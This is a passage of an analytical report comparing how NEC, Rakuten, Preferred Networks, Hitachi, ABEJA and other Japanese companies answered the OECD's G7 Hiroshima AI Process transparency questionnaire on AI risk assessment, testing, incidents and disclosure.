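Some of NEC's answers on security are more precise than those from other Japanese companies. NEC scans its internet-facing servers for weaknesses four times a year, and an Information Security Strategy Meeting reviews the company's security measures twice a year. An auditor with access to NEC's records could check both statements. However, they concern NEC's computer systems in general, and the server scans would not find a weakness in a model that a customer runs on an isolated network.

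NEC also looks for insiders who might leak information, using a system that flags unusual behaviour. When the OECD asked specifically about access to model weights, NEC replied that each business owner decides what information is important and manages it strictly, but did not say whether that includes weights. NEC said it has no reward programmes.

In its most informative example, NEC changed its policy on image-generation services because it judged that they carried a higher risk of piracy and other copyright infringement than text generation. This is evidence that a risk assessment led to a new rule, and most of NEC's other answers give no such evidence. NEC does not explain what the rule requires or whether it stopped any service.

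### cotomi and the second report

NEC released the first version of its own language model, cotomi, in 2023, but does not name it in the April 2025 report. The closest reference is in an answer on the Sustainable Development Goals, where NEC says that it provides "models with lightweight configurations" to limit their effect on the environment. NEC's answers about external assessments and the bias dataset may cover cotomi, but NEC does not say whether they do.

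NEC launched the third version of cotomi in July 2025, three months after filing its report. It can divide a business task into parts, choose a tool for each and connect to business systems. If the insurer's assistant had these abilities, it might draft the mistaken letter and also close the claim. The error would still score 0 under CVSS if nobody had exploited a weakness.

NEC also builds on other companies' models. NEC (2026) announced in April that it would work with the US company Anthropic to develop products for finance, manufacturing and local government, using Anthropic's desktop agent Claude Cowork. Anthropic has filed its own reports in both rounds, so readers interested in how the underlying model behaves would need to read those as well as NEC's.

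NEC filed its second report in the third quarter of 2026. The OECD gives "independent external testing" as one example of evidence in Version 2.0's question about release decisions. It also asks which groups can use a company's channels for reporting risks and incidents, with separate rows for business customers and the general public. A company that deals only with its customers can show this by ticking a few boxes. The OECD does not define "independent" beside the box for "independent third-party red teaming", so a test by a group company might qualify under the meaning NEC used in 2025.

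## Rakuten and Preferred Networks: a consumer-services group and a model developer

Most of NEC's customers are businesses with contracts, so it can explain its AI systems to them in private. Many of Rakuten's customers are ordinary people who shop, invest or make phone calls through its services. Preferred Networks is closer to a research laboratory. It designs chips, builds supercomputers and trains a family of language models called PLaMo. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues) lists Rakuten's report at 14 pages and Preferred Networks' at 13.

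Preferred Networks' April 2025 report was more open than Rakuten's about training data, but it did not explain more precisely how the company tests its models, although a company that trains language models might be expected to. Rakuten trains models too, so the contrast between the two companies is less clear than it looks.

### Rakuten's unnamed risk categories

In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), Rakuten says it sorts AI risks into categories based on the NIST Risk Management Framework, the OECD's AI principles, Japan's AI Guidelines for Business and, where it applies, the EU's AI Act. Like KDDI, it does not name any of the categories or any use of AI that it would refuse. Rakuten probably means NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, but it leaves out the word "AI", and NIST also has an older Risk Management Framework for information security.

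When the OECD asked about ways of measuring risk, Rakuten gave its general definition of risk, "uncertainty that may affect the achievement of management objectives", and did not describe a measure for AI. The definition is almost the same as KDDI's.

### Who reviews a new service

Rakuten is more specific about who examines an AI system before release:

- The department for AI safety and security runs general security and safety tests.
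- The quality control department adds "shipment checks" meant to reduce AI risks.
- The departments in charge of intellectual property review the system.
- A privacy specialist reviews it together with the departments for privacy and legal compliance.

Rakuten says it requires the intellectual property and privacy reviews for systems it releases "as a provider", so a tool that only employees use may not need them. Rakuten does not say who makes the final decision, or what happens if only the privacy specialist objects.

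Rakuten also says it completed risk assessments for 48 use cases from January to March 2025, working with experts in each category of risk. This shows that the procedure was in use, but Rakuten does not give the total number of AI uses in the group, so the 48 could be nearly all the new uses or a small share of them. It also does not say how many assessments led to a change or stopped a project.

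### Tests in a staging environment

Rakuten does not mention red teaming in its answer on testing. In its answer on security, it says it takes account of prompt injection and data poisoning, in which someone tampers with a model's training data. It assesses cybersecurity risks using two public lists of threats to AI: a top ten of security risks for language models from OWASP, a software security foundation, and ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems from the US research organisation MITRE. Both can help testers decide what to try, but Rakuten does not describe a test based on either or report a result.

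Asked about secure test environments, Rakuten replied that it runs all tests "in a staging environment, not a production environment". Staging is a separate copy of a service where developers try out changes, and production is the version customers use. Like KDDI's isolated environment, staging keeps failed tests from affecting customers, but it does not protect any real customer data that developers copy into it.

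In late 2026, hackers stole customer data from a staging system at Rakuten Securities, the group's online brokerage, and the company had not masked the data to hide customers' details, according to *Rakuten Securities Breach Exposed Customer Data in Staging* (Lojo, 2026). The news site Nippon.com reported that 1.68 million sets of customer asset data were exposed (*1.68 M. Customer Asset Data Sets Exposed at Rakuten Securities*, 2026). The theft has no known connection with AI and does not contradict Rakuten's answer, which was about where tests take place, but it shows why "staging" is an incomplete answer to a question about security.

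Rakuten's guardrails remove personal data and harmful information from the inputs and outputs of generative AI, but only within its own services. In February 2025, two months before the report, the company released its language model Rakuten AI 2.0 for anyone to download, according to *Rakuten AI in 2025*. When people run the model on their own computers, those guardrails do not apply, so any protection from Rakuten depends on how it trained and tested the model itself. The company says it removes personal, harmful, sexual and violent content from training data and analyses bias, but it gives no findings. It mentions Rakuten AI 2.0 by name only in Part 7, where it describes the benefits of its AI.

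### Incidents that affect consumers

Rakuten grades an incident by its type and its impact, which includes financial losses, damage to users, business interruption and harm to reputation. It then investigates the cause, takes steps to prevent a recurrence and monitors whether those steps work.

Counting damage to users matters for a consumer business. If an AI shopping assistant wrongly tells a customer that a snack contains no peanuts and she has an allergic reaction, Rakuten loses almost no money and its website keeps running. The incident could still receive a high grade because she was harmed. Under CVSS, the scoring system that NEC uses before shipment, the same mistake would score 0. Rakuten does not publish the grades or explain how it weighs one serious injury against, say, a small overcharge to 100,000 people.

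It is also unclear what the customer would learn. When the OECD asked about sharing incident information, including with the public, Rakuten said its computer security response team discloses "appropriate information" and works with ministries, other companies and organisations that fight cybercrime. It did not mention consumers. Rakuten exchanges information about AI-specific "risk events" with Japan AISI and the AI Governance Association, a Japanese industry group, so it has at least one channel that would separate AI errors from ordinary security problems.

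Rakuten records every vulnerability in a central database, whether its own staff or an outsider found it. Since 2023 it has run a Vulnerability Disclosure Program through which outsiders can report vulnerabilities, but it does not say whether it pays them. Unlike SoftBank, Rakuten does not say how many AI incidents it has had, if any.

### Checking the claim about the AI & Data Committee

Rakuten told the OECD that an AI & Data Committee oversees its work on AI governance, research, security, public policy and data use, and that the board of directors regularly hears about the main decisions. *Responsible AI*, on Rakuten's website, describes the same committee and reporting to the board. It lists the same five areas, except that the first is now "AI risk management" instead of "AI governance".

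The claim therefore matches the company's public policy, but this is weak confirmation because several sentences are nearly identical in the two texts, and Rakuten probably adapted one from the other. The policy also contains no minutes, decisions or number of assessments, so outsiders cannot use it to check the figure of 48.

The policy adds detail on how a project reaches the reviewers. A business unit that plans to use AI can go to a single consultation service, which brings in the relevant departments. A specialised team assesses risks using "AI risk indicators", which Rakuten does not publish but could have mentioned when the OECD asked about metrics.

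Rakuten's answers also fall short of its published principles. In its 2024 AI Code of Ethics, Rakuten promises "clear and understandable explanations" of how it develops, tests and deploys its models. When the OECD asked about public documentation a year later, Rakuten said only that it "plans to release the relevant documents" to comply with laws and regulations. It answered "N/A" to the question about sharing the results of risk evaluations.

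### What Preferred Networks says about red teaming

Preferred Networks classifies risks according to Japan's AI Guidelines for Business and the guidelines of QA4AI, a Japanese group that works on AI product quality. It has turned these into its own AI Quality Guidelines, which projects must follow, but its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) does not list risks or risk levels. The company belonged to government groups working on the AI Guidelines for Business and on the reporting framework itself.

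It mentions red teaming in four answers:

| Subject of the OECD's question | Preferred Networks' answer |
|---|---|
| Testing before a system leaves development | It is "considering implementing" red teaming for its language-model products |
| Independent experts | An external organisation "will" carry out red teaming |
| Copyright and other intellectual property | Red teaming takes place "as necessary" |
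| Response to weaknesses and new risks | Before release, products undergo red teaming and third-party evaluations "as necessary" |

The first two answers describe a plan, while the last two seem to describe an established practice. All of them can be true if the company had already attacked some of its other products, such as industrial software, but had not yet started on language models. The company could also have written "as necessary" without ever having found it necessary. Or different departments may have written the answers.

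The answer on testing deserves the most weight because it responds to a direct question from the OECD and mentions language models. It indicates that Preferred Networks was not regularly red teaming PLaMo in April 2025. The company says in its answer on the benefits of AI that PLaMo was already on the market by then, so the red teaming it was considering would have come after the launch of at least one product.

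Preferred Networks is firmer about computer security. It says security testing is mandatory for products and that it checks whether a system is ready for release. Like Rakuten, it runs tests in an environment separate from the live service.

### Planned tests for bias

The company's account of bias testing also varies. In one answer, it says "our plan" is to evaluate AI systems with AnswerCarefully, BBQ and the OWASP list, and to use the results to improve the systems' behaviour. In two others, it says only that it is considering using AnswerCarefully and BBQ.

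BBQ measures whether a model falls back on stereotypes. A typical question describes two people, one old and one young, and asks which of them is bad with computers. If the text does not say, the model should answer that it cannot tell. BBQ is in English and covers prejudices in the United States, so a good score would be incomplete evidence that a model specialising in Japanese avoids stereotypes. AnswerCarefully is Japanese and would cover some of what BBQ misses. The OWASP list is a list of ten risks rather than a benchmark, so a company has to design its own tests for each risk. Preferred Networks does not describe any such tests.

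These answers are still useful. "We are considering" shows that the tests were not yet part of normal practice, whereas Rakuten's "general security and safety-related tests" could describe either a thorough programme or a short one.

### PLaMo's data and weights

Preferred Networks gives its most specific answer on the sources of training data. It replies "Yes" and, as an example, links to a blog post, a research paper and a page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, all about PLaMo 100B. Other developers can examine and dispute these documents. The company does not say whether it publishes as much about its other models.

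Preferred Networks is much vaguer on copyright. It says the AI Quality Guidelines "clearly state" how staff should handle training data, but does not tell the OECD what the guidelines require.

The OECD also asked how companies limit access to unreleased model weights. Preferred Networks replied that it chooses security measures for each product after security testing, but it did not mention weights. This is a significant omission for a company that trains its own models, because a thief with a copy of the weights could run the model without the product. Measures designed for each product might not protect the copy on the developers' computers. The company does say that it monitors system logs and changes to employees' access rights, which could help detect such a theft.

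### No incidents, and notices to users

Preferred Networks told the OECD, "At present, we have not experienced any incidents involving advanced AI systems". Like SoftBank, which made a similar statement, the company does not give a threshold for what counts as an incident. The statement's meaning also depends on what counts as "advanced". Preferred Networks develops systems for autonomous driving, and it does not say whether a fault in one would count.

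Preferred Networks is clearer than Rakuten about whom it would tell. It would inform contract customers as their contracts require, and users of its other services through release notes "or other reasonable means". This at least includes users, but many people never read release notes, so they are a poor way to reach someone who has already acted on a wrong answer.

### Checking the claim about the AI policy

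Preferred Networks reported that it publishes its risk management policies and practices as its AI policy, and it provided a link. The policy, now part of *AI Governance* on the company's website, consists mainly of three principles. The company promises to explain what its technology can and cannot do, to consider every risk it can imagine, and not to turn away from inconvenient discoveries. The company also makes general commitments on fairness, privacy and security.

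Preferred Networks does publish a policy on risk, which supports half of the claim, but the page it cites describes no practices, such as tests, incident procedures or rules for handling data. Those are presumably in the AI Quality Guidelines. The company's answers to the OECD contain more detail about its practices than the page does.

Preferred Networks also says in its report that it does not disclose test results "unless required by contract". It describes significant limits on performance in its terms of use and user guides, which may satisfy the first principle, but outsiders cannot compare those descriptions with the test results.

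### Does training models lead to more specific answers?

| Subject | Rakuten | Preferred Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Completed risk assessments | 48 in three months | No number |
| Tests of how a language model behaves | General description | Under consideration |
| Sources of training data | Only what the law requires, except for trade secrets | Links to documents on PLaMo 100B |
| Protection of model weights | "Appropriate access control" for AI models and services | Depends on the product |
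| Telling users that they are dealing with AI | "N/A" | Internal rule that AI products should be recognisable |
| Labelling AI-generated content | "No" | Notice in the service's interface |

Preferred Networks' report is clearly stronger than Rakuten's on training data. One would expect this from a company with experience of building models, and researchers already customarily publish papers about how they trained a model. The report is not stronger on safety tests or the protection of weights, although a model developer should have the most to report on those subjects too. Rakuten gives more detail about its reviewers, its handling of vulnerabilities and the number of assessments, as might be expected of a large group with many services.

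Two companies are too few to establish a pattern, and Rakuten also develops models. In March it released Rakuten AI 3.0, which it described as Japan's largest high-performance AI model (Rakuten, 2026). The contrast in the last two rows is more surprising, because Preferred Networks explains how people can recognise AI and Rakuten, which deals with far more consumers, does not. Rakuten answered "N/A" to the question about notices without explaining why, though it may have thought the question did not apply to it.

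### The second round

Rakuten's second report used Version 2.0 of the form, which lists isolating staging systems and using synthetic, anonymised or dummy data as separate security measures for testing. Rakuten's 2025 answer covered only isolation. Version 2.0 also has a box for vulnerability disclosure programmes, separate from paid rewards. The box applies only to programmes that protect people who report weaknesses from legal liability, and Rakuten did not say in 2025 whether its programme does so.

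A second report from Preferred Networks had not yet appeared on the OECD's list by 30 November 2026. It would be especially informative because in 2025 the company described red teaming and bias tests as things it might do or intended to do. The company still has time to be included in the next analytical report. The OECD's *Inside AI risk management* (2026) gives the deadline as 15 January 2027.

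## Hitachi, ABEJA and the companies that joined later

Hitachi, an industrial group with businesses in transport, energy and information technology, had no language model of its own when it answered the OECD in November 2025, unlike Rakuten and Preferred Networks, which had both trained language models. The original questionnaire included questions about unreleased model weights and the sources of training data. In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), Hitachi twice cites its lack of a model as a reason for not doing or disclosing something, once on testing and once on training data.

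A company that uses a model trained by someone else has no training process of its own to describe, but it still chooses the model, connects it to documents or equipment, and decides when the result is good enough for a customer. Hitachi says more about who does these checks than about what they check for.

### Hitachi's rule for high risk

Hitachi defines risks through its principles for the ethical use of AI, which set standards for project planning, "social implementation" (building and introducing the system) and maintenance. Seven subjects apply in all three phases: safety, privacy, fairness, responsible development and use, transparency, security and compliance with the law. Hitachi classifies a risk as high if it affects human life or fundamental human rights, or influences people's emotions and thoughts.

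Hitachi's rule depends only on the kind of harm, while SoftBank also counts users and revenue. An advantage of Hitachi's approach is that a tool used by only ten doctors can still be high risk. The part about emotions and thoughts is harder to apply. A chatbot that keeps lonely people company clearly qualifies, but almost anything a language model writes, even a meeting summary, somewhat influences what its reader thinks. Hitachi gives no examples and no minimum degree of influence, so its staff could apply the rule to nearly every language-model project or to very few.

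The rule also doesn't mention financial loss. In June, Hitachi (2026) announced that it would develop AI tools with OpenAI to modernise customers' older systems, starting with financial institutions. Such a tool could, for example, rewrite a bank's program for calculating interest and introduce an error that underpays 200,000 customers by a small amount every month. This error does not obviously affect anyone's life, basic rights or emotions, so the project might count as ordinary despite the total loss.

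Every Hitachi project has a general risk assessment when staff prepare the estimate. If the project is high risk, a specialised committee also carries out an "AI Ethics Risk Assessment". Hitachi does not tell the OECD who sits on the committee, how many projects it has assessed or whether it can reject one. The OECD had asked how test results lead to action, but at the estimate stage there is not yet a system to test.

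Hitachi's research division has an AI Ethics Committee that may work in a similar way. According to Hitachi's research website, each research centre assesses itself with a checklist, and the committee reviews the results and gives feedback. The review brings in colleagues from other fields, but they start from what the researchers have written about their own work.

### Independent checks and customers' tests

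Hitachi says it does not have third parties assess language models before release, because it does not "develop or provide in-house LLMs." For the AI-based systems it does build, it says a "third-party organization (independent from the development process)" verifies the quality and the customer carries out acceptance tests.

The words in brackets require independence only from the development process, so Hitachi's own quality assurance division could qualify. NEC used "independent external testing" in a similarly broad sense.

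In an acceptance test, a customer tries the finished system before agreeing to take it over. Customers know their own work better than any laboratory does, and they have a strong reason to find faults. But they usually check the system against the contract, so they may not think to test for problems the contract does not mention, such as hidden instructions in documents or unequal treatment of job applicants. Hitachi does not say whether it gives customers test cases or advice for finding such problems.

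The company also says it has numerical measures for quality, accuracy and bias, but it doesn't name them, give any results or say what score a system needs.

### What the builder of a system has to test

Hitachi's reason for not commissioning assessments of language models is sound for some dangers. The company that trained a model can best test whether it can help someone make a biological weapon, and it would be wasteful for every customer to repeat that work. But the supplier's tests cannot show how the model behaves with documents, tools and users the supplier has never seen.

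In slides on healthcare from January, the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) divides testing into stages. General benchmarks measure the accuracy, safety and fairness of the underlying model. The next tests use samples from the intended use to check for harmful output, hallucinations and breaches of regulations. Once the system is running in a clinic, monitoring draws on real data and usage patterns. These stages would suit other industries.

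Suppose an assistant for railway engineers searches a railway's maintenance manuals and uses another company's language model to answer questions about repairs. The search finds the right page for 95% of questions, and the model reports that page accurately 98% of the time. If a wrong page always leads to a wrong answer, the assistant is right in 0.95 × 0.98 = 93.1% of cases. About one answer in 14 is wrong, although the model misreports only one correct page in 50.

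Suppose the supplier releases a new version that writes better English but follows Japanese manuals less closely, and the 98% falls to 90%. The assistant is then right in 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% of cases, and its errors have more than doubled even though Hitachi changed nothing. The builder therefore needs to repeat its pre-release tests whenever the supplier changes the model.

| Possible fault in the assistant | Who can best test for it | What Hitachi told the OECD |
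|---|---|---|
| The model helps with a dangerous request unrelated to railways | Mainly the supplier | No third-party assessment of language models |
| The assistant finds the wrong page or misquotes the right one | Hitachi, with the railway's manuals | It measures accuracy, but gives no method or result |
| An instruction hidden in a maintenance note changes the answer | Hitachi | Its ethics checklist covers AI security risks; no such test described |
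| Further training on the railway's data makes the model less careful | Hitachi | It checks the training data; no retest of the model described |
| A new version of the model makes more mistakes | Hitachi and the railway | It has monitoring after release; no retest described |
| Engineers trust a wrong answer | The railway, with Hitachi's help | Customers carry out acceptance tests |

The row on further training is especially relevant to Hitachi, which says it does not disclose the data it uses for "customer-specific tuning" to anyone except the customer. This suggests that Hitachi adapts models as well as installing them. Tuning can change how a model responds to requests unrelated to the new data, so the supplier's safety results may no longer apply. If a company has altered a model, the fact that it has no model of its own is a weak reason to skip an outside assessment.

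Hitachi's answers are good evidence that its systems are checked before release, in an environment separate from the live service. They describe who does the checking, but do not show that anyone tests for most of the faults in the table. The company may well do so, since a quality division that checks industrial systems would have reason to look at wrong answers.

Hitachi is more specific about machinery. It helped to shape ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report on functional safety, and says it has developed AI for controlling industrial plants on the same principle. The principle is that certain functions keep the equipment safe while AI controls it. For example, if the AI called for a dangerous pressure, a separate function could keep the pressure within the limit, regardless of how the AI reached its decision. This works well where engineers can measure the danger and set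 a limit, but nobody can set a comparable limit for a false sentence in a repair manual.

### What Hitachi discloses

A company in Hitachi's position could usefully publish which models it uses, which of the supplier's tests it relies on, how its own typical products perform, and what it does when a model changes. It could do this without revealing customers' documents. Even naming just the supplier would help, because suppliers such as OpenAI and Anthropic have filed their own reports.

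Hitachi names no supplier in its 2025 answers. When the OECD asked for public documentation on what Hitachi's systems can and cannot do, the company provided ten links, including its ethics principles, a 2023 announcement about a generative AI centre and a notice about a book. None of their titles mentions test results. Hitachi's customers, much like NEC's, learn about the uses and limits of AI from contracts and specifications.

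Hitachi says its divisions follow written procedures for responding to incidents and report to an AI Supervisory Committee, which has outside advisers. It reports incidents to outsiders as laws and contracts require, but does not disclose them publicly. When asked whether it documents the steps taken after incidents, Hitachi replied that it keeps response rules for each type of incident. Having these rules does not show that it records what it did in a particular case. Hitachi does not give the number of incidents and has no reward programme.

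### Hitachi's second report

Hitachi filed again two quarters after its first report, this time using Version 2.0. This version suits Hitachi better because respondents can leave blank any stages of an AI system's lifecycle that do not apply to them, and the OECD accepts thresholds based on a harm's severity as well as on a model's capabilities. Hitachi's 2025 rule would answer only part of the question about thresholds, because it lists kinds of harm but does not specify how severe they must be.

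The new question about release decisions allows a better comparison of the two reports than the boxes for testing methods do. In 2025 Hitachi described quality checks, acceptance tests and a committee, but did not say who made the final decision on release. An answer naming that person or body would be new information, even if the procedure had not changed.

Hitachi's use of other companies' models was also growing. In May, Hitachi (2026) announced a partnership with Anthropic and plans to use advanced AI in the work of about 290,000 employees. That makes it a large-scale deployer of AI as well as a builder of systems for customers, but its 2025 answers were mostly about the systems it builds for customers.

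Hitachi may also be moving from using models toward developing them. In July, after the reporting period for the second report, Hitachi (2026) announced that it would work with the chipmaker NVIDIA on a system in which several AI agents run industrial sites together. Hitachi plans to test how machines are controlled in digital twins, computer simulations of real equipment. It also joined a group that helps build open models for AI in the physical world. If that work leads to a model of its own, Hitachi can no longer give the reason it gave in 2025 for not having a model assessed.

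### ABEJA: a small company with a published model

ABEJA is far smaller than Hitachi but has published a language model, so more of the original questions applied to it. Bogen and colleagues class ABEJA as medium-sized, which the OECD defines as 50 to 249 employees. Hitachi has more than a thousand times as many employees as ABEJA. They list ABEJA's report at ten pages and Hitachi's at 18.

In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), ABEJA sorts risks by who is affected and which of their rights or interests are at stake, taking account of the use, the user and what the AI infers. This focuses on the person harmed, whereas the definitions of risk that KDDI and Rakuten use start from the company's objectives. However, ABEJA does not name its classes of risk or say which would lead it to turn down a project. It says elsewhere that it does not accept contracts for AI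 that "poses human rights issues".

ABEJA's project teams must consult the legal team responsible for AI risk before development starts, and that team assesses the risks and decides how to reduce them. The release rule is as firm as SoftBank's. AI systems have to undergo predefined tests, "and only those that pass are released". Similar steps apply to large-scale additional training. If the results are poor, ABEJA may retrain the model.

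ABEJA does not name the tests it uses. It says it finds accepted methods by reading the literature, which could lead to demanding tests or very light ones. Asked when it tests in secure environments, ABEJA replied that this depends on the circumstances and that it always tests before release, without specifying when it uses a secure environment.

ABEJA's answer on copyright is weaker still. The company says it prevents output that resembles the training data by using an enormous amount of data. But a model can memorise a passage that occurs many times in its training data, however much other text it is trained on, so volume alone is not a reliable safeguard. For confidentiality, ABEJA relies mainly on using public information, but public web pages can contain personal details such as home addresses.

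ABEJA is more open than Hitachi about incidents. It says it would disclose them in the public repository where people download its model, and on screen in the services it runs. People who have already downloaded the model may never return to the repository to see a warning. Outsiders can report problems through open discussion in the same repository. This is convenient for reporting a biased answer but risky for a security weakness, because attackers can read the discussion before ABEJA fixes it. ABEJA does not say whether it has had an incident.

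OECD (2025) found that larger technology firms tend to have more advanced practices, and size explains some of ABEJA's answers. The company has fewer than 250 employees, too few to reasonably expect a separate committee for every kind of risk. Its head of AI risk management runs the company-wide seminars, and on insider threats the company cites internal rules instead of a detection programme.

But many of the gaps have little to do with size. ABEJA must already know which predefined tests it uses and what counts as a pass, so publishing a list would take little time. It has no reward programme, but neither do Hitachi and NTT. ABEJA also plans to disclose incidents publicly, while Hitachi discloses none. That difference probably has more to do with ABEJA having a public model than with its being small.

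### Ubie and Cognisant

Ubie is about the same size as ABEJA. Inoue and Kazama (2026), who both work at Ubie, write that it was founded in May 2017 and had 220 staff in January 2026, with offices in Japan and the United States. A doctor and an engineer founded the company, which provides hospitals with a generative AI service and patients with what it calls a medical AI partner. With these products, Ubie fits the role of application developer in Version 2.0.

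Kyushu University Hospital's *九州大学病院とUbie、肥満症診療における生成AI活用に向けた連携を開始* (2026) announces a study in which Ubie's service will support patients with obesity between appointments about a month apart. A patient taking weight-loss medicine might tell the service that she has been vomiting for two days and ask whether to take her next dose. A model's high score on general medical questions does not show that the service using it would tell her to contact the hospital. If the service gives bad advice, her doctor might not hear of it for weeks.

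Ubie's July talk *Leveraging AI in Healthcare and Our Efforts to Ensure Its Safety* (2026) argues that developers have to plan for review by medical experts from the start, because false information can directly harm patients. In its April guide to AI safety in healthcare, the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) likewise puts risk assessment in the design phase, before model selection. A company that follows this order can reject a model that does not suit its patients, instead of adding safeguards to one it has already chosen.

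Ubie filed its first report using Version 2.0 of the form, which has a box for describing how an organization identifies risks to vulnerable groups. This is directly relevant to Ubie's patients. The form fits hospitals less well, because the OECD recommends that model and application developers answer its question about receiving incident reports, but doesn't recommend the question to deployers. The patient in the example would probably complain to her hospital, which is the deployer, and Ubie could correct the fault only if the hospital passed the complaint on.

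Cognisant LLC is the most recent Japanese company to file a report. Its name differs by one letter from that of Cognizant, the US technology-services company. The OECD's list of reports gives each company's country and reporting period but not its industry, size or role, so the list doesn't show what kind of AI Cognisant develops or uses.

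## How detailed and comparable the reports are

None of the nine Japanese companies that filed in the first round reported a test result for any AI model. SoftBank and Preferred Networks said they had had no incidents, and the other seven did not give a number. On many other subjects, one company described a procedure, another cited a policy and a third left the question unanswered, so readers can rarely compare the answers directly.

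Some answers are easy to compare but contain almost no information. When the OECD asked whether companies use incident reports to identify risks, NTT, SoftBank, KDDI, NEC and Fujitsu all replied "yes". Fujitsu's description of its vulnerability scanner is far more detailed, but readers have no description of another scanner to compare it with.

### The nine reports side by side

In the table below, "stated" means the company says it does something or gives the information. "Planned" means it intends to do it, is considering or researching it, or would do it if an incident occurred. "Denied" means the company says it does not do it or, in the incidents column, that it has had none. "Not answered" means the company gave no answer or one too vague to classify, and a dash means the point is unresolved. The entries for NTT are based on its original text of April 2025.

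| Company | Risk levels named | Tests of AI behaviour | Outside testers | Test result | Number of incidents | Public incident reports | Reward programme | Provenance marking in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTT | Stated | Stated | Stated | Not answered | Not answered | Not answered | Denied | Depends on agreement |
| SoftBank | Stated | Stated | Not answered | Not answered | Denied | Planned | Denied | Planned |
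| KDDI | Not answered | Not answered | Not answered | Not answered | Not answered | Not answered | Denied | Planned |
| Fujitsu | Not answered | Stated | Not answered | Not answered | Not answered | Stated | Not answered | Denied |
| NEC | Not answered | Stated | Stated | Not answered | Not answered | Denied | Denied | Not answered |
| Rakuten | Not answered | Not answered | – | Not answered | Not answered | Stated | Not answered | Denied |
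| Preferred Networks | Not answered | Planned | Planned | Denied | Denied | Planned | – | Stated |
| Hitachi | Stated | Not answered | Denied | Not answered | Not answered | Denied | Denied | – |
| ABEJA | Not answered | Not answered | – | Not answered | Not answered | Planned | Denied | – |

In the table, "stated" covers claims of very different strength. NTT only "seeks" outside testers, and Hitachi names a high level of risk but no other levels. Fujitsu and Rakuten disclose incidents through channels built for computer security, and Rakuten promises only "appropriate information". Hitachi's denial that it uses outside testers applies only to language models. The table therefore shows readers where to find answers, but adding up its cells would not rank the companies fairly.

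Six companies say they have no reward programmes, the most denials in any column. The OECD asked about these programmes directly, and a company can admit that it has none without revealing anything about its products. The questionnaire partly explains the lack of test results, because the OECD asked how companies test and mentioned results only later, in a question about what they publish. Companies could still have included results.

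SoftBank and Preferred Networks both reported zero incidents, although the OECD had not asked for a number. A company that had incidents would have little reason to volunteer the number, so readers cannot tell from the seven gaps in this column which companies had problems.

Eight of the nine companies had a language model when they filed, either their own or a subsidiary's. Only four of those eight described a test of how an AI system behaves, so having a model does not explain which companies described testing. A fifth company, Preferred Networks, was considering such tests.

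Provenance marking was rare. Only Preferred Networks said that it labels AI-generated content, with a notice in the service's interface. NTT said that it does not routinely label text because a message identifying it as AI-generated "may affect the user experience", and that it leaves the matter to its service agreements. In its analysis of the first round, the OECD likewise found little use of watermarks, cryptographic signatures and similar tools outside some large firms.

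### The OECD's analysis

The OECD published that analysis, *How are AI developers managing risks?* by Karine Perset and Sara Fialho Esposito, on 25 September 2025. It describes the practices in each of the questionnaire's seven subject areas, based on the 20 reports available to them. It summarizes what companies said they do, and the OECD did not score the reports or test whether the claims were true.

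The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* finds that companies classify risks in many ways, though they often start from the same documents, such as the OECD's AI principles and the EU's AI Act. It also finds that developers of highly capable models set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. Companies that serve consumers publish model cards or similar documents, while those that sell to businesses disclose information mainly through contracts.

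The finding about contracts fits NEC, Fujitsu and Hitachi well. Rakuten is an exception to the finding about consumer companies because it told the OECD only that it planned to release the relevant documents.

The Japanese reports are a poor test of the OECD's finding that larger technology firms tend to have more advanced practices. The OECD counts any organisation with 250 or more employees as large, so Preferred Networks is in the same class as NTT. ABEJA, the only Japanese company in the first round with fewer than 250 employees, filed too late to be included in the analysis.

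The OECD does not assess any Japanese company individually in its summary or press release, though the press release names NTT and Fujitsu as examples of participants. In the summary, the OECD acknowledges that comparability is "sometimes limited" because its definition of advanced AI was broad enough to include both developers of the most capable models and small teams working on retrieval systems or regional language models.

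### The Brookings study

Bogen and colleagues published a more critical assessment in January 2026 through the Brookings Institution, a US think tank. They used three kinds of evidence:

- **Reports.** They read 24 of the 25 first-round reports, including all nine from Japan, along with earlier analyses. The report from India is not in their list.
- **A survey.** They received 110 responses from researchers, companies, policymakers and public interest groups. Most questions were open-ended.
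- **Interviews.** They spoke to people who had helped design the questionnaire, to civil society groups and to staff at major AI developers and deployers.

The survey is the weakest of the three because the researchers recruited respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so the answers may not represent the wider AI community. Brookings discloses that its donors include Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all filed reports, and that one of the researchers has since moved to Amazon Web Services. The donors gave general, unrestricted support, and the study is not especially favorable to large developers.

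Bogen and colleagues found that most answers were "high-level and difficult to verify". Companies described red teaming and safety evaluations but rarely gave error rates or benchmark scores. Most did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned or were trying out. Both criticisms apply to the Japanese reports. NTT's report, for example, describes current and planned incident handling together, and Preferred Networks' answers on red teaming differ between questions.

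They do not discuss any Japanese company by name, but one of their groups, telecommunications operators and IT services firms, covers much of the Japanese list. They write that these companies fitted AI into their existing risk management, with ethics committees, security rules and legal reviews. The companies' reports were methodical but showed "limited engagement with AI-specific challenges", such as the risks of the most capable models.

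SoftBank and Fujitsu described methods specific to AI: fixed adversarial questions for each category of risk at SoftBank, and automated attacks on language models at Fujitsu. Neither company reported what it had found. KDDI's interviews and NEC's security checks were less specific to AI.

The researchers also suggest seven points that a good answer on risk could cover. None of them requires a company to reveal secrets, and the Japanese reports contain at least a partial example of most:

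| What a good answer would explain | Closest Japanese examples |
|---|---|
| How the company decides which risks matter most | SoftBank compares the use with lists of regulated uses and sectors, then considers users and revenue |
| Which harms its rules cover, both everyday and extreme | Hitachi names harm to life and basic rights, and influence on emotions and thoughts |
| Whether safety staff are independent of product teams | KDDI uses internal auditors; NEC uses testers from outside the project |
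| Who decides in high-risk cases | SoftBank requires executives to confirm the assessment |
| When checks happen and who carries them out | SoftBank lists steps from planning to monitoring; ABEJA's legal team assesses risks before development |
| Whether the board of directors oversees AI risk | Rakuten's board regularly hears about the main decisions; Fujitsu's board receives the discussions of an outside ethics committee |
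| Which measures go beyond the legal minimum | Hard to tell, because the Japanese guidelines that companies cite are voluntary |

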